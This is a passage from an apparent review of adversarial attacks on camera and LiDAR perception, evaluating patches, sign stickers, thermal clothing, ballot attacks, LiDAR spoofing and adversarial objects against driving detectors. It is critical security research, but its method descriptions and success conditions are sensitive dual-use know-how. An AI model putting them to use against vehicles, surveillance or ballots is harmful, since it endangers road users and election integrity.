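ModelNet40 tests whether a model can name a single object, whereas a self-driving car has to find objects in a whole street. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool for testing such systems on object detection and on segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of a scan. Most testing tools require users to install their model inside the tool, which often causes software conflicts. LiDAR-SHIELD leaves the model where it is and sends it requests for basic information, a prediction or a gradient.

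For detection, the tool can shift, remove or add points. When each point in the KITTI street scans could move by up to 10 cm, a detector called PointPillars kept only 10.6% of its original mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Another detector, SECOND, kept 65.5%. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least under this attack.

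But two of the results fail the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. In one, an attack added 300 points to a scan. SECOND kept 65.3% of its score when the added points could move by up to 0.5 m, but 71.1% when they could move by up to 0.7 m. An ideal attack would not get weaker under the larger limit, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that the larger limit let points drift away from the most influential places. If so, the search missed changes that it had found under the smaller limit.

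The other result concerns LENet, a segmentation network. Without an attack, the average overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones was 64.7. PGD, with full access to the gradients and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, reduced this score to 38.3. Square Attack reduced it to 19.5 with the same budget, even without gradients.

Hidden gradients could explain this, but the step size may be a simpler explanation. PGD took 40 steps of one fortieth of the budget each, so a value could reach its limit only if all 40 steps went in the same direction. Rerunning PGD with larger steps or more of them would show which explanation is right. Until then, the PGD scores should not be used to judge how robust LENet is.

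The tool makes attacks easier to repeat but not necessarily stronger. Its white-box attacks use whatever gradient the model returns, so if a defence hides that gradient, the user still has to write a substitute, as with any adaptive attack.

### Attacks or natural corruption?

Corruption tests measure how well a model handles damage that wasn't designed to fool it, such as sensor noise or a partly hidden object. RobustBench's separate leaderboards for corrupted images average accuracy over several types and levels of damage. ModelNet-C applies changes such as occlusion, scaling and rotation to the ModelNet40 test set, and ModelNet40-E (2025) is a newer benchmark of the same kind. Robo3D tests detection and segmentation on corrupted LiDAR data.

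The case for corruption tests is that every sensor produces noise, while few people have a reason to attack a given system. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Averaging over corruptions is also easier to justify than averaging over attacks, because fog and noise occur with some frequency regardless of the model, whereas an attacker looks for whatever works best. But models can overfit to corruption tests too. Ji and colleagues report that, on the RobustPointSet benchmark, training on altered data doesn't help much against types of corruption that were not in the training set.

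Adversarial tests can find rare failures that random tests miss. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one in a billion inputs, so a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Yet 1,000 cars that each process ten scans a second for ten hours a day would produce 360 million scans daily, and the fault would appear about every three days. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, random noise within the same limits is very unlikely to do so.

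A model can fail every adversarial test and still cope well with ordinary noise, because random noise usually moves a model's score far less than an attack of the same size, as in the linear classifier with 1,000 pixels. For a system that nobody is likely to attack, corruption tests on realistic data are the better guide to how often it will fail. If someone has a reason to attack the system, a good corruption score does not show that it is safe, and the defender needs an adaptive test.

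## How well do attacks on camera systems work in the physical world?

Attacks on camera systems can work in the physical world, but usually less well than digital tests suggest. The gap varies widely. Some attacks on one ballot classifier lost less than one percentage point when printed, while attacks on the traffic-sign readers in commercial cars nearly always failed. Digital attackers choose the exact value of every pixel the model receives, but physical attackers can change only an object, the light that falls on it or the camera, and they don't control what happens to the picture after that.

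### Between the file and the model

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps. The attackers design a pattern on a computer, manufacture it, wait for a camera to capture it, and fool the model. The pattern can change at every step after the first. Printers can't reproduce every colour. From far away, several details merge into one pixel, and from the side, the pattern looks narrower. Sun and shadow change its brightness. The system may then resize, crop or denoise the picture before the model receives it.

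Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how printers and cameras alter a pattern. They printed three patches on a professional printer and photographed them with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the digital version, but this count includes changes of a single brightness level, and 78.26% of pixels differed even between photographs of the same unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest change to any pixel value, a more informative measure, averaged 221 levels out of 255 after printing and 75 between the repeated photographs. Digital attacks often change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, so camera noise alone can be much larger than their changes in some pixels.

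### Designing for many views at once

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used to make the adversarial turtle, prepares a pattern for these changes in advance. Instead of fooling the model on one picture, the attacker looks for a pattern that fools it on average over many simulated views:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(F(\tau(x')),\,t\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[d\big(\tau(x'),\,\tau(x)\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

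The attacker draws each $\tau$, a possible change of view such as a rotation or dimmer light, at random from a chosen range $\mathcal{T}$. As before, $t$ is the target class, and $d$ is a distance measure. The budget applies to the pictures after the change of view, so it limits how different the object looks to the camera. Attackers average the gradient over a sample of views at each step. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ranges, including rotations of up to 15° either way and changes in contrast, brightness and size. The pattern may still fail in views outside the chosen range.

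The earlier linear classifier shows why this makes the pattern easier to see. It had 1,000 weights of ±0.01 and gave one photograph a score of 0.2, which an attacker could cancel by changing every pixel by 0.02, or about five levels. Suppose that in a second view the pattern shifts slightly, and 250 of its 1,000 parts fall on weights of the opposite sign. The pattern then lowers the score by only (750 − 250) × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.1, so the attack fails unless the attacker doubles the change to each pixel.

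With EOT, the attacker doesn't change those 250 parts, because a change that helps in one view hurts in the other. Changing each of the remaining 750 by 0.027 works in both views. If only 200 parts have the same effect in every view, each must change by 0.1, or about 25 levels, which people are much more likely to notice.

Attackers often add two penalties to the loss so that the pattern survives printing and photography:

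$$L_{print} = \sum_{r,s}\, \min_{c \in C} \|p_{r,s} - c\|, \qquad L_{TV} = \sum_{r,s} \sqrt{(\delta_{r+1,s}-\delta_{r,s})^2 + (\delta_{r,s+1}-\delta_{r,s})^2}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are a pixel's row and column. The printability term adds up how far each colour $p_{r,s}$ in the pattern is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours the printer can produce. The smoothness term, or total variation, compares each pixel of the perturbation with its neighbours below and to the right. In a fine chequerboard of zeros and ones, every pixel adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the penalty, while a pattern of large blocks adds to it only along the blocks' edges. A distant camera blurs the chequerboard to grey but can still make out the blocks. People can see them too, which is a drawback for the attacker.

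### Patches, stickers, camouflage and light

A patch covers a small part of the scene but can change that part completely. Thys and colleagues, for example, printed a picture that stopped a detector from finding the person who held it. Patches are easy to use but work only from a limited range of angles. In their survey, Wang and colleagues add that attackers usually design a patch by pasting it flat onto a photograph, which doesn't account for how the patch bends around a curved object.

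Sticker attacks on road signs change only selected parts of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues introduced the best-known method, RP2, in 2018. Their stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, although people could still recognise it as a stop sign.

Camouflage covers most of an object's surface with an adversarial texture. Attackers put the texture on a 3D model and render it from many angles, much as MeshAdv does with shapes, so the design allows for curved surfaces. FCA, a 2022 method, covers an entire vehicle to hide it from detectors at several viewpoints. But the attacker has to repaint or wrap the whole vehicle.

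Light attacks change an object's appearance without touching it, using a projector, a laser, a shadow or reflected light. They leave no trace once the light is gone, but they depend on the surrounding light. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, compared three light attacks with their own attack, AdvWT, which imitates dirt, rust and peeling paint on road signs. The table shows average success rates against eight classifiers on two sets of sign images. The last column shows how natural 32 people rated the signs, from 1 to 5.

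| Attack | Success, Hybrid set | Success, GTSRB-HQ set | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 85.4% | – |
| AdvWT | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |
| None (real sign) | – | – | 4.17 |

These success rates come from edited images. On the Hybrid set, the classifiers also misread 2–17% of the unaltered signs, so the attacks did not cause every error. For the physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed altered signs and show photographs that the classifier misread, but they give no success rate. Their method searches for a particular pattern of damage that weather is unlikely to produce by chance, although they present the damage as building up naturally.

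### What should a physical test measure?

Researchers who survey physical attacks agree that these are harder than digital attacks, but emphasise different criteria when judging them. Wei and colleagues, who cover more than 150 papers, describe a trade-off between effectiveness (fooling the model), stealth (escaping people's notice) and robustness (working across scenes, models and conditions). In the example with 1,000 pixels, the attacker gained robustness by making a stronger, more visible change.

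Wang and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and called for shared test data and a uniform physical test. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, made a similar request after reviewing 94 attacks. Counting methods also differ between surveys. Guesmi and colleagues credit the survey by Wei and colleagues with only 41 attacks.

A uniform test would be most useful for stealth, which researchers currently measure in ways that can't be compared. Irshad and colleagues asked people to rate how natural the signs looked, while Biton and colleagues reported the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the change to the picture. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) asked six election-security experts to vote on which changes to a printed ballot were too faint to notice.

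Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that tests on single pictures are a useful baseline but not enough to judge a surveillance system. Such a system also tracks people across frames and may combine ordinary and thermal cameras, so an attack that hides someone in one frame may achieve nothing. Li and colleagues speak of fatal threats in their survey of 2D and 3D attacks, but grant that most attacks skip the full pipeline. Whether the threat is that serious depends on how well attacks still work in a complete system.

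### Printed ballots

Kamal and colleagues tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They used six attacks with full access to the classifiers to make 144,000 adversarial examples, which they then printed and scanned. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under the three strongest attacks. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

| Classifier | ℓ∞, digital | ℓ∞, printed | ℓ2, digital | ℓ2, printed | ℓ1, digital | ℓ1, printed |
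|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

An accuracy of 50% can mean a serious failure, because half the test bubbles were blank and the classifiers often read every bubble as filled.

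The attack that worked best digitally did not always work best after printing. Against VGG-16, the ℓ∞ attack caused an error every time digitally but never after printing. A tester who printed only that attack would have called the classifier safe, although the ℓ1 attack still reduced its accuracy to 70.8%. Kamal and colleagues also found that the patterns that printed most faithfully did not work best. The ℓ0 attack had the smallest average printing error but hardly fooled any classifier, since it could change only one pixel.

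Printing and denoising both contributed to the gap. After scanning, the researchers passed every image through a network trained to remove printing noise, but the attacks had been designed for the classifier alone. An attacker who planned for the denoiser might do better. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the model, since CaiT was almost as vulnerable on paper as on screen, even with the denoiser.

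### Learning the attack with a projector

Biton and colleagues made patches for five objects, including a model car and a stop sign, and measured two detectors' confidence that the object was there. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch edited into the picture, and 0.90 with the same patch printed and stuck on, so printing removed most of the effect. But the digital patches were not very strong, and the researchers made them with a software library's default settings, so patches designed more carefully for print might lose less of their effect.

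Their alternative, PAPLA, optimises the patch in the physical scene instead of in simulation. A projector casts a patch onto the object, a camera photographs the result, and the attack algorithm adjusts the patch and repeats the process, so the search accounts for the real colours, light and camera noise. Against the detector YOLOv3, a projected patch reduced confidence in the stop sign to 0, while a printed one left it at 1.00. For the model car, the figures were 0.16 and 0.96.

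The improvement made the attack easier to see, which fits the trade-off that Wei and colleagues describe. Projected patches changed the image about four times as much as printed ones in ℓ2 norm, partly because the projector also lit the surroundings. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra light rather than the learned pattern.

The test conditions also favoured the attack. Most tests used small objects no more than 1.5 metres from the camera. The attack worked best at 1.5 metres, but the detector couldn't find the model car beyond that distance even without a patch, so the detector was already close to failing. Biton and colleagues call the method robust to changes in lighting, but their lab tests of this covered only 100–400 lux, and full sunlight can be more than 60 times as bright. They did demonstrate the attack outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign.

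When the researchers gave the detector a second viewpoint by using a two-lens camera and took the higher of the two confidence scores, its confidence in the model car under attack rose from 0.16 to 0.59.

### Thermal cameras

An attack on thermal cameras kept much more of its effectiveness in the physical world than the printed patches did. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put insulating patches inside a coat, where they are invisible to the eye but show up as dark squares in thermal images. They chose the arrangement using EOT on a 3D model of a clothed person and tested it on YOLOv9, with full access to the detector. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer.

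| Clothing | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Patches in random places | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Patches in optimised places | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The comparison with random patches separates the effect of the design from that of the material. Optimising the arrangement added 48 percentage points digitally and about 54 in both physical settings. The design therefore kept its advantage in the physical world, but the effect of simply wearing insulation weakened.

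This attack probably transfers well to the physical world because it avoids several problems that usually weaken physical attacks. The pattern consists of large squares, so it has no fine detail to blur and no colours to print. Zhu and colleagues also built their 3D models from real thermal photographs, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. However, when the air is above about 30°C, the patches are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. In the success rates, a person also counts as missed unless the detector is at least 70% confident. An operator who accepted a lower confidence would miss fewer people but get more false alarms.

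### Objects beside the road

A simulation can also exaggerate how well an attack works by ignoring what blocks the camera's view. *SABER* tests this with an adversarial object that stands beside a vehicle and disrupts detectors that combine six cameras into a map of the surroundings. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the vehicle next to a plain grey cylinder but misses or misplaces it next to the adversarial object. This comparison excludes errors that any object in that position would cause.

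When the simulation let other vehicles and objects hide parts of the adversarial object, as they would on a real street, the attack's success rate fell from 61.3% to 45.4% against the detector BEVDet and from 40.5% to 24.5% against BEVFormer. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the vehicle's true position by at least 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Placement also mattered. A single object in a random, clearly visible position succeeded 17.5% of the time against BEVDet. Ten such objects succeeded 79.3% of the time, but that many strange objects on one street would be hard to overlook. The physical test consists of photographs in which the detector misplaced a car or reported one that wasn't there, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

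### Commercial traffic-sign readers

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's traffic-sign reader. Later tests of commercial cars usually involved a single model, so it was unclear whether the results applied to others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested four cars from leading brands in the United States.

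They reproduced three sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector: a version of RP2, and two later attacks that they call SIB and FTE. They designed the stickers using two public models and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. The FTE paper had reported 89.8%, including a success on one commercial car, but FTE fooled none of the four cars in this test.

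Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register it. To create a fake sign, one success is enough. If a car has $m$ chances to register a sign and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$, the probabilities for the whole approach are

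$$P_{hide} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{fake} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five chances and an 80% success rate on each, an attacker hides a real sign only 33% of the time but creates a fake one more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers applied this idea to stop-sign attacks on public models, averaging over several speeds and memory times. The table shows results for hiding attacks with full access to the model and for attacks transferred to six other models.

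| Attack | Full access, per frame | Full access, whole approach | Transferred, per frame | Transferred, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access to the model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25–30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames at 5–10 metres. A car would therefore almost certainly detect the sign before reaching it, which the 56.8% average does not show.

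Memory can't fully explain why attacks fail on commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were against a car with it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much. The formulas also treat each chance to detect the sign as independent. If the same glare affects the camera throughout the approach, an attack may hide the sign more often than the formulas predict.

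The test drives may also have understated the danger. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, so the car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. At 30 mph it would take about 2 seconds and have far fewer chances to detect the sign.

Two old attacks defeated one car's stop-sign reader every time, so a particular car can be badly exposed. But these results don't support calling attacks that hide signs from commercial cars "fatal threats" in general. Fake signs may be a greater danger, though the tests on the four cars didn't cover them. SIB has one version that hides a sign with stickers and another that creates a fake sign with a printed poster. When these were transferred to other models, the estimated success rate over the whole approach to the sign was 12.4% for the stickers and 64.2% for the posters.

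The same reasoning supports Dela Cruz and colleagues' demand for tests over time. Indoors, the thermal clothing hid its wearer in about 80% of frames, and the researchers sampled three frames per second. If each frame were independent, the wearer would stay hidden for all 15 frames of a five-second period only 3.5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but we can't work out how much higher from a per-frame success rate. Researchers would have to report how long a person stays hidden without a break.

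## How well do attacks on LiDAR systems work in the physical world?

Attackers can make a real LiDAR sensor miss a pedestrian, even when the sensor is on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The evidence is weaker for complete self-driving vehicles, which crashed or stopped when attacked in a test at 15 km/h or less. It is also weak for attacks that use specially shaped objects, whose high success rates come mostly from simulation.

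### From laser pulses to detected objects

A LiDAR sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo takes time $t$ and light travels at speed $c$, the sensor records the point

$$p = o + r\,u, \qquad r = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $o$ is the sensor's position, $u$ the direction of the pulse and $r$ the distance to the surface. An echo that takes 100 nanoseconds therefore gives a point 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions and also records how strong each echo was.

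Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, turns these points into objects:

1. It uses a detailed map to discard points outside the area of interest, then divides the rest into a grid of vertical columns.
2. It summarises each column in eight numbers, such as the number of points and their greatest height.
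3. A neural network estimates whether each column belongs to an object, and to what class.
4. The software groups promising columns into candidate objects. It rejects candidates with an average confidence of 0.1 or less, or with three points or fewer.
5. It fits a box around each remaining candidate and tracks the box from scan to scan.

In most digital attacks on point clouds, the attacker can move any point in any direction. In a real scan, the sensor fixes the direction $u$ of each beam, so a point can move only along its beam. Reshaping a surface moves many points together, and placing an object in front of a wall also removes the points from the part of the wall it hides.

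The attacker can't choose where the beams land either. The sensor that recorded the KITTI street scans has rows of beams about 0.4° apart. At 20 metres the rows are 14 cm apart, so three or four of them hit an object 50 cm tall. At 40 metres, only one or two do. As the car approaches, the rows land on different parts of the object, and a bump that fooled the detector in one scan may fall between two rows in the next.

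Attackers have two ways to work within these limits. In LiDAR spoofing, they send false laser returns to the sensor, which can create points where no surface exists or hide a real surface. They can also place an adversarial object in the scene whose shape produces genuine echoes that mislead the detector. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes the main weakness of each method. Spoofers must keep their signals correctly aimed and timed as the sensor moves, while an adversarial object affects only a small part of the scene and may fool only certain models.

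### The first attacks

Early spoofers replayed a sensor's own pulses, which could only produce false points farther away than the spoofer. Later ones could also make points appear closer. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) examined whether such points could create a false obstacle. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, Apollo's preprocessing had prevented earlier attacks from doing so. The new attack accounted for the preprocessing and searched a limited range of angles and distances for points that Apollo would detect as an obstacle. The survey lists its success rate as 75%.

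That result depended on the detector. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) reports that the same false points did not affect two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced a more general attack that is based on occlusion and doesn't require access to the model. A car 40 metres away returns only about 1/64 as many points as one 5 metres away, and a partly hidden car also returns few. Detectors have to accept these sparse patterns as cars, so an attacker can fake a nearby car by imitating such a pattern, even though a real car at that distance would return far more points. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 80% and report that the attack fooled three types of detector.

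Cao and colleagues instead tried to design objects that the system would either miss or mislabel. They took the beam directions from a real street scan, calculated where each beam would hit their object, and deleted the background points behind it. Apollo counts the points in each column, which gave them no useful gradient because the count changes only when a point crosses a column's border. They replaced this step with a "soft count" that divides each point between neighbouring columns. A point 30% of the way from one column's centre to the next counts as 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so even a tiny movement changes both counts. They could then use gradients to adjust the object's vertices, with a penalty to keep its surface smooth.

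Tu and colleagues (2020) designed the rooftop mesh described earlier, which hides the car beneath it. Li and colleagues report that it has an 80% success rate and that the same mesh works on different vehicles.

### Physical or simulated?

Li and colleagues label both the adversarial objects and the rooftop mesh "physical" in their table, but they write in the text that both teams tested only in simulation. The 80% for the rooftop mesh is therefore a simulated result, despite the label. The text is wrong about the adversarial objects, because Cao and colleagues 3D-printed theirs and report that they consistently misled the LiDAR system on a moving car. The 71% in the table may still come from simulation, since Li and colleagues do not give the setting.

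The label "physical" seems to mean only that an attack could be built, whether or not anyone has built it and measured the result. A reader who used the table to compare digital and physical success rates would partly be comparing digital attacks with simulations, and could conclude that the gap is small. Measuring the gap requires running the same attack on the same detector in both settings.

It is also unclear whether the false-obstacle attack was tested in the physical world. Li and colleagues say that it fooled a real-world self-driving system, but they also describe the attackers as adding points to an existing point cloud. The attack is missing from a later list of spoofing attacks tested in the physical world.

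### Newer sensors and faster cars

That list comes from *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier tests they found, the target moved at 5 km/h or less and the attacker was within 15 metres of it.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Sato and colleagues examined newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses at random. Some also give the pulses a fingerprint, a pattern the sensor expects in the echo. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, notes that these features make it hard to inject a chosen pattern of points. An attacker can instead flood the sensor with false returns that drown out the real echoes, which doesn't require predicting the scan. Sato and colleagues hid five cars this way, but flooding succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting.

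For the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues developed a version of flooding that uses rough knowledge of the scan's timing to get past fingerprints. They then tested both versions on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR sensor on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

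| Distance to pedestrian | Flooding, no fingerprint: success | Missed without attack | Adapted flooding, fingerprint: success | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

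With the sensor without fingerprints, the detector found the pedestrian every time at 20–40 metres when there was no attack, and almost never during one. Speed made little difference.

For the fingerprinting sensor, the attack clearly worked at 50–70 metres. At 20–30 metres, its 50% success rate was no higher than the detector's ordinary 51% miss rate. Unless Sato and colleagues excluded pedestrians that the detector would have missed anyway, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance. They attribute the lower success rate to the attack equipment sometimes failing to pick up the sensor's signal, and suggest that better equipment could fix this.

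Sato and colleagues use 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, which excludes reaction time. A car that first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres has 10 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to react before it must brake. The adapted attack could therefore still delay braking for too long, but a fast system might stop in time.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a complete vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car. During a flooding attack, it failed to detect the car and drove into it. In another test, it stopped for a wall that existed only as false points. The vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h in the first test and 15 km/h in the second, and they give no success rates.

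These tests show that false returns can change what a vehicle does, but they don't show how a modern commercial car would respond. The vehicle had an older sensor with a predictable scan. Its software found objects by grouping nearby points, so the crash also provides little evidence about neural networks. Flooding removes the data that any detector needs, whereas most attacks on point clouds exploit how a particular model interprets the data.

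A false wall, like a fake traffic sign, might be dangerous even if it appears only briefly, for example by causing hard braking. With the car moving at 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues placed an average of about 1,000 false points in front of it at 20–30 metres, but only when it used the older sensor.

### Adversarial objects under common rules

Researchers had tested adversarial objects with different sensors, detectors and definitions of success. In July 2025, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, restated the problem in a form that covers most of them:

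$$\min_{M}\; \sum_{P} L\big(f,\, G(P, M, t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(M) = \text{true}$$

$M$ is the object's mesh and $t$ is its position and orientation. $G$ adds the mesh to a scan $P$ by calculating where the beams hit it, $f$ is the detector, and $L$ is lower when the detector does worse. The condition $\Phi$ requires that someone could build the object. No formula fully expresses this condition, so attackers limit the object's size and add the mesh smoothness loss.

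One of the attack's losses multiplies the overlap between a predicted box and the real car by the detector's confidence. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.72, which the attack can reduce by shifting the box or lowering the confidence.

The protocol uses separate scans to design and test an object. It measures accuracy in 3D and from above, and describes the object's visibility by how far its vertices moved, its smoothness, its volume and its area from above. It also includes an important control, a plain sphere on the car's roof.

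The table shows how much of its 3D precision each detector lost with the sphere, with a mesh made by Tu and colleagues' method, and with one of Cheng and colleagues' own meshes. The attackers had full access to the detector. They designed the meshes using KITTI, then tested them on KITTI and CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Tu, KITTI | Cheng, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Tu, CARLA | Cheng, CARLA |
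|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 27.9% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 41.3% | 46.1% |

These figures are relative drops in precision, not the share of cars that disappeared, so they can't be compared directly with the 80% reported for the original rooftop mesh. A loss of 35.2% on PointRCNN, for example, means that its precision fell from 78.7% to about 51%.

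The comparison with the sphere is more informative. The sphere did more damage to PV-RCNN than Tu and colleagues' mesh did in both tests. On the CARLA scans, it did at least as much damage as either optimised mesh to three of the four detectors. Much of the effect there comes from putting any large object on a car, which the detectors probably seldom saw in training.

Optimising the shape mattered more in a separate test of PointPillars in simulated traffic. When a car cut in ahead, the detector's precision was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with Cheng and colleagues' mesh. The benefit of optimising the shape therefore seems to depend heavily on the detector.

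Cheng and colleagues also printed one of their objects, put it on a small car and showed that it worked on a real LiDAR system. They conclude that simulation can be an effective substitute for physical tests, but a single demonstration without a success rate is weak support for this. In their main tests, they set the strength of every echo to zero, although real detectors often use echo strength, which varies between sensors.

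### Pedestrians carrying ordinary objects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, used things people already carry instead of printing strange shapes. Their method searches for a combination of action, object and pose, such as holding an umbrella over the head, that makes a pedestrian hard to detect. It generates 3D models from text and uses the detector's gradient to choose the words. For the physical tests, the researchers chose from 13 real objects.

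In CARLA, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on PointRCNN, compared with 79.3% for the researchers' own version of Tu and colleagues' attack. They then tested their attack with a real 128-beam sensor on a stationary vehicle as people walked towards it. The success rate on PointRCNN was 84.6%, about 10 percentage points lower than in simulation. Across six detectors, the success rate ranged from 81.6% to 90.6%. When people walked across the sensor's view instead, the range fell to 72.0–83.2%.

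The physical test is better evidence than a simulation alone, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the search. Averaged over the six detectors, random choices of action, object and pose succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for optimised choices. For the physical test, Li, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed people carrying the same objects in an ordinary way. If detectors often miss such people, that is a serious safety problem even without an attacker.

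A sound physical test therefore needs two controls: how often the detector misses the unaltered target, and how often it misses the target with an ordinary object in the same place. As with the traffic-sign attacks, researchers should also report results by distance. Tests on recorded scans, such as LiDAR-SHIELD's, can't replace these controls.

### Attacking only the most important parts of a scan

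*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) edits recorded scans within limits based on spoofing. It divides the view of an object into 1°-wide slices called frustums. To find the slices that matter most, it calculates how each point affects the detector's output and adds up the results over thousands of scenes. The resulting map works for a whole class of objects, so the attack doesn't need a new search for each car.

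The attack hid 96.55% of cars in the nuScenes street scans with 20 altered slices. A digital imitation of the 2024 flooding attack hid 78.29% with the same number of slices. In KITTI, the attack hid 97.00% of pedestrians with three slices, compared with 74.25% for the imitation.

You and colleagues used no sensor, but they added aiming errors of the size that spoofers had measured, and the success rate stayed above 94%. They also simulated the weaker control that an attacker has over a fast-moving target. These checks make the result more plausible, but they don't cover everything that can go wrong on a road. The main tests used cars only 5–8 metres away. At high speed, a car would have to detect an obstacle from much farther away to stop in time.

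The table shows the kind of evidence behind each result. Percentages in different rows often measure different things.

| Study | Attack | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | False obstacles | Edited scans in Apollo, going by the survey's description | 75% success |
| Cao and colleagues | Adversarial objects | Simulation; real sensor on a moving car | 71% success, setting unclear |
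| Tu and colleagues | Rooftop mesh | Simulation | 80% success |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | False cars | Real stationary sensor; setting of the success rate unclear | 80% success |
| Sato and others, 2024 | Flooding | Real stationary sensor; driving simulation | Five cars hidden |
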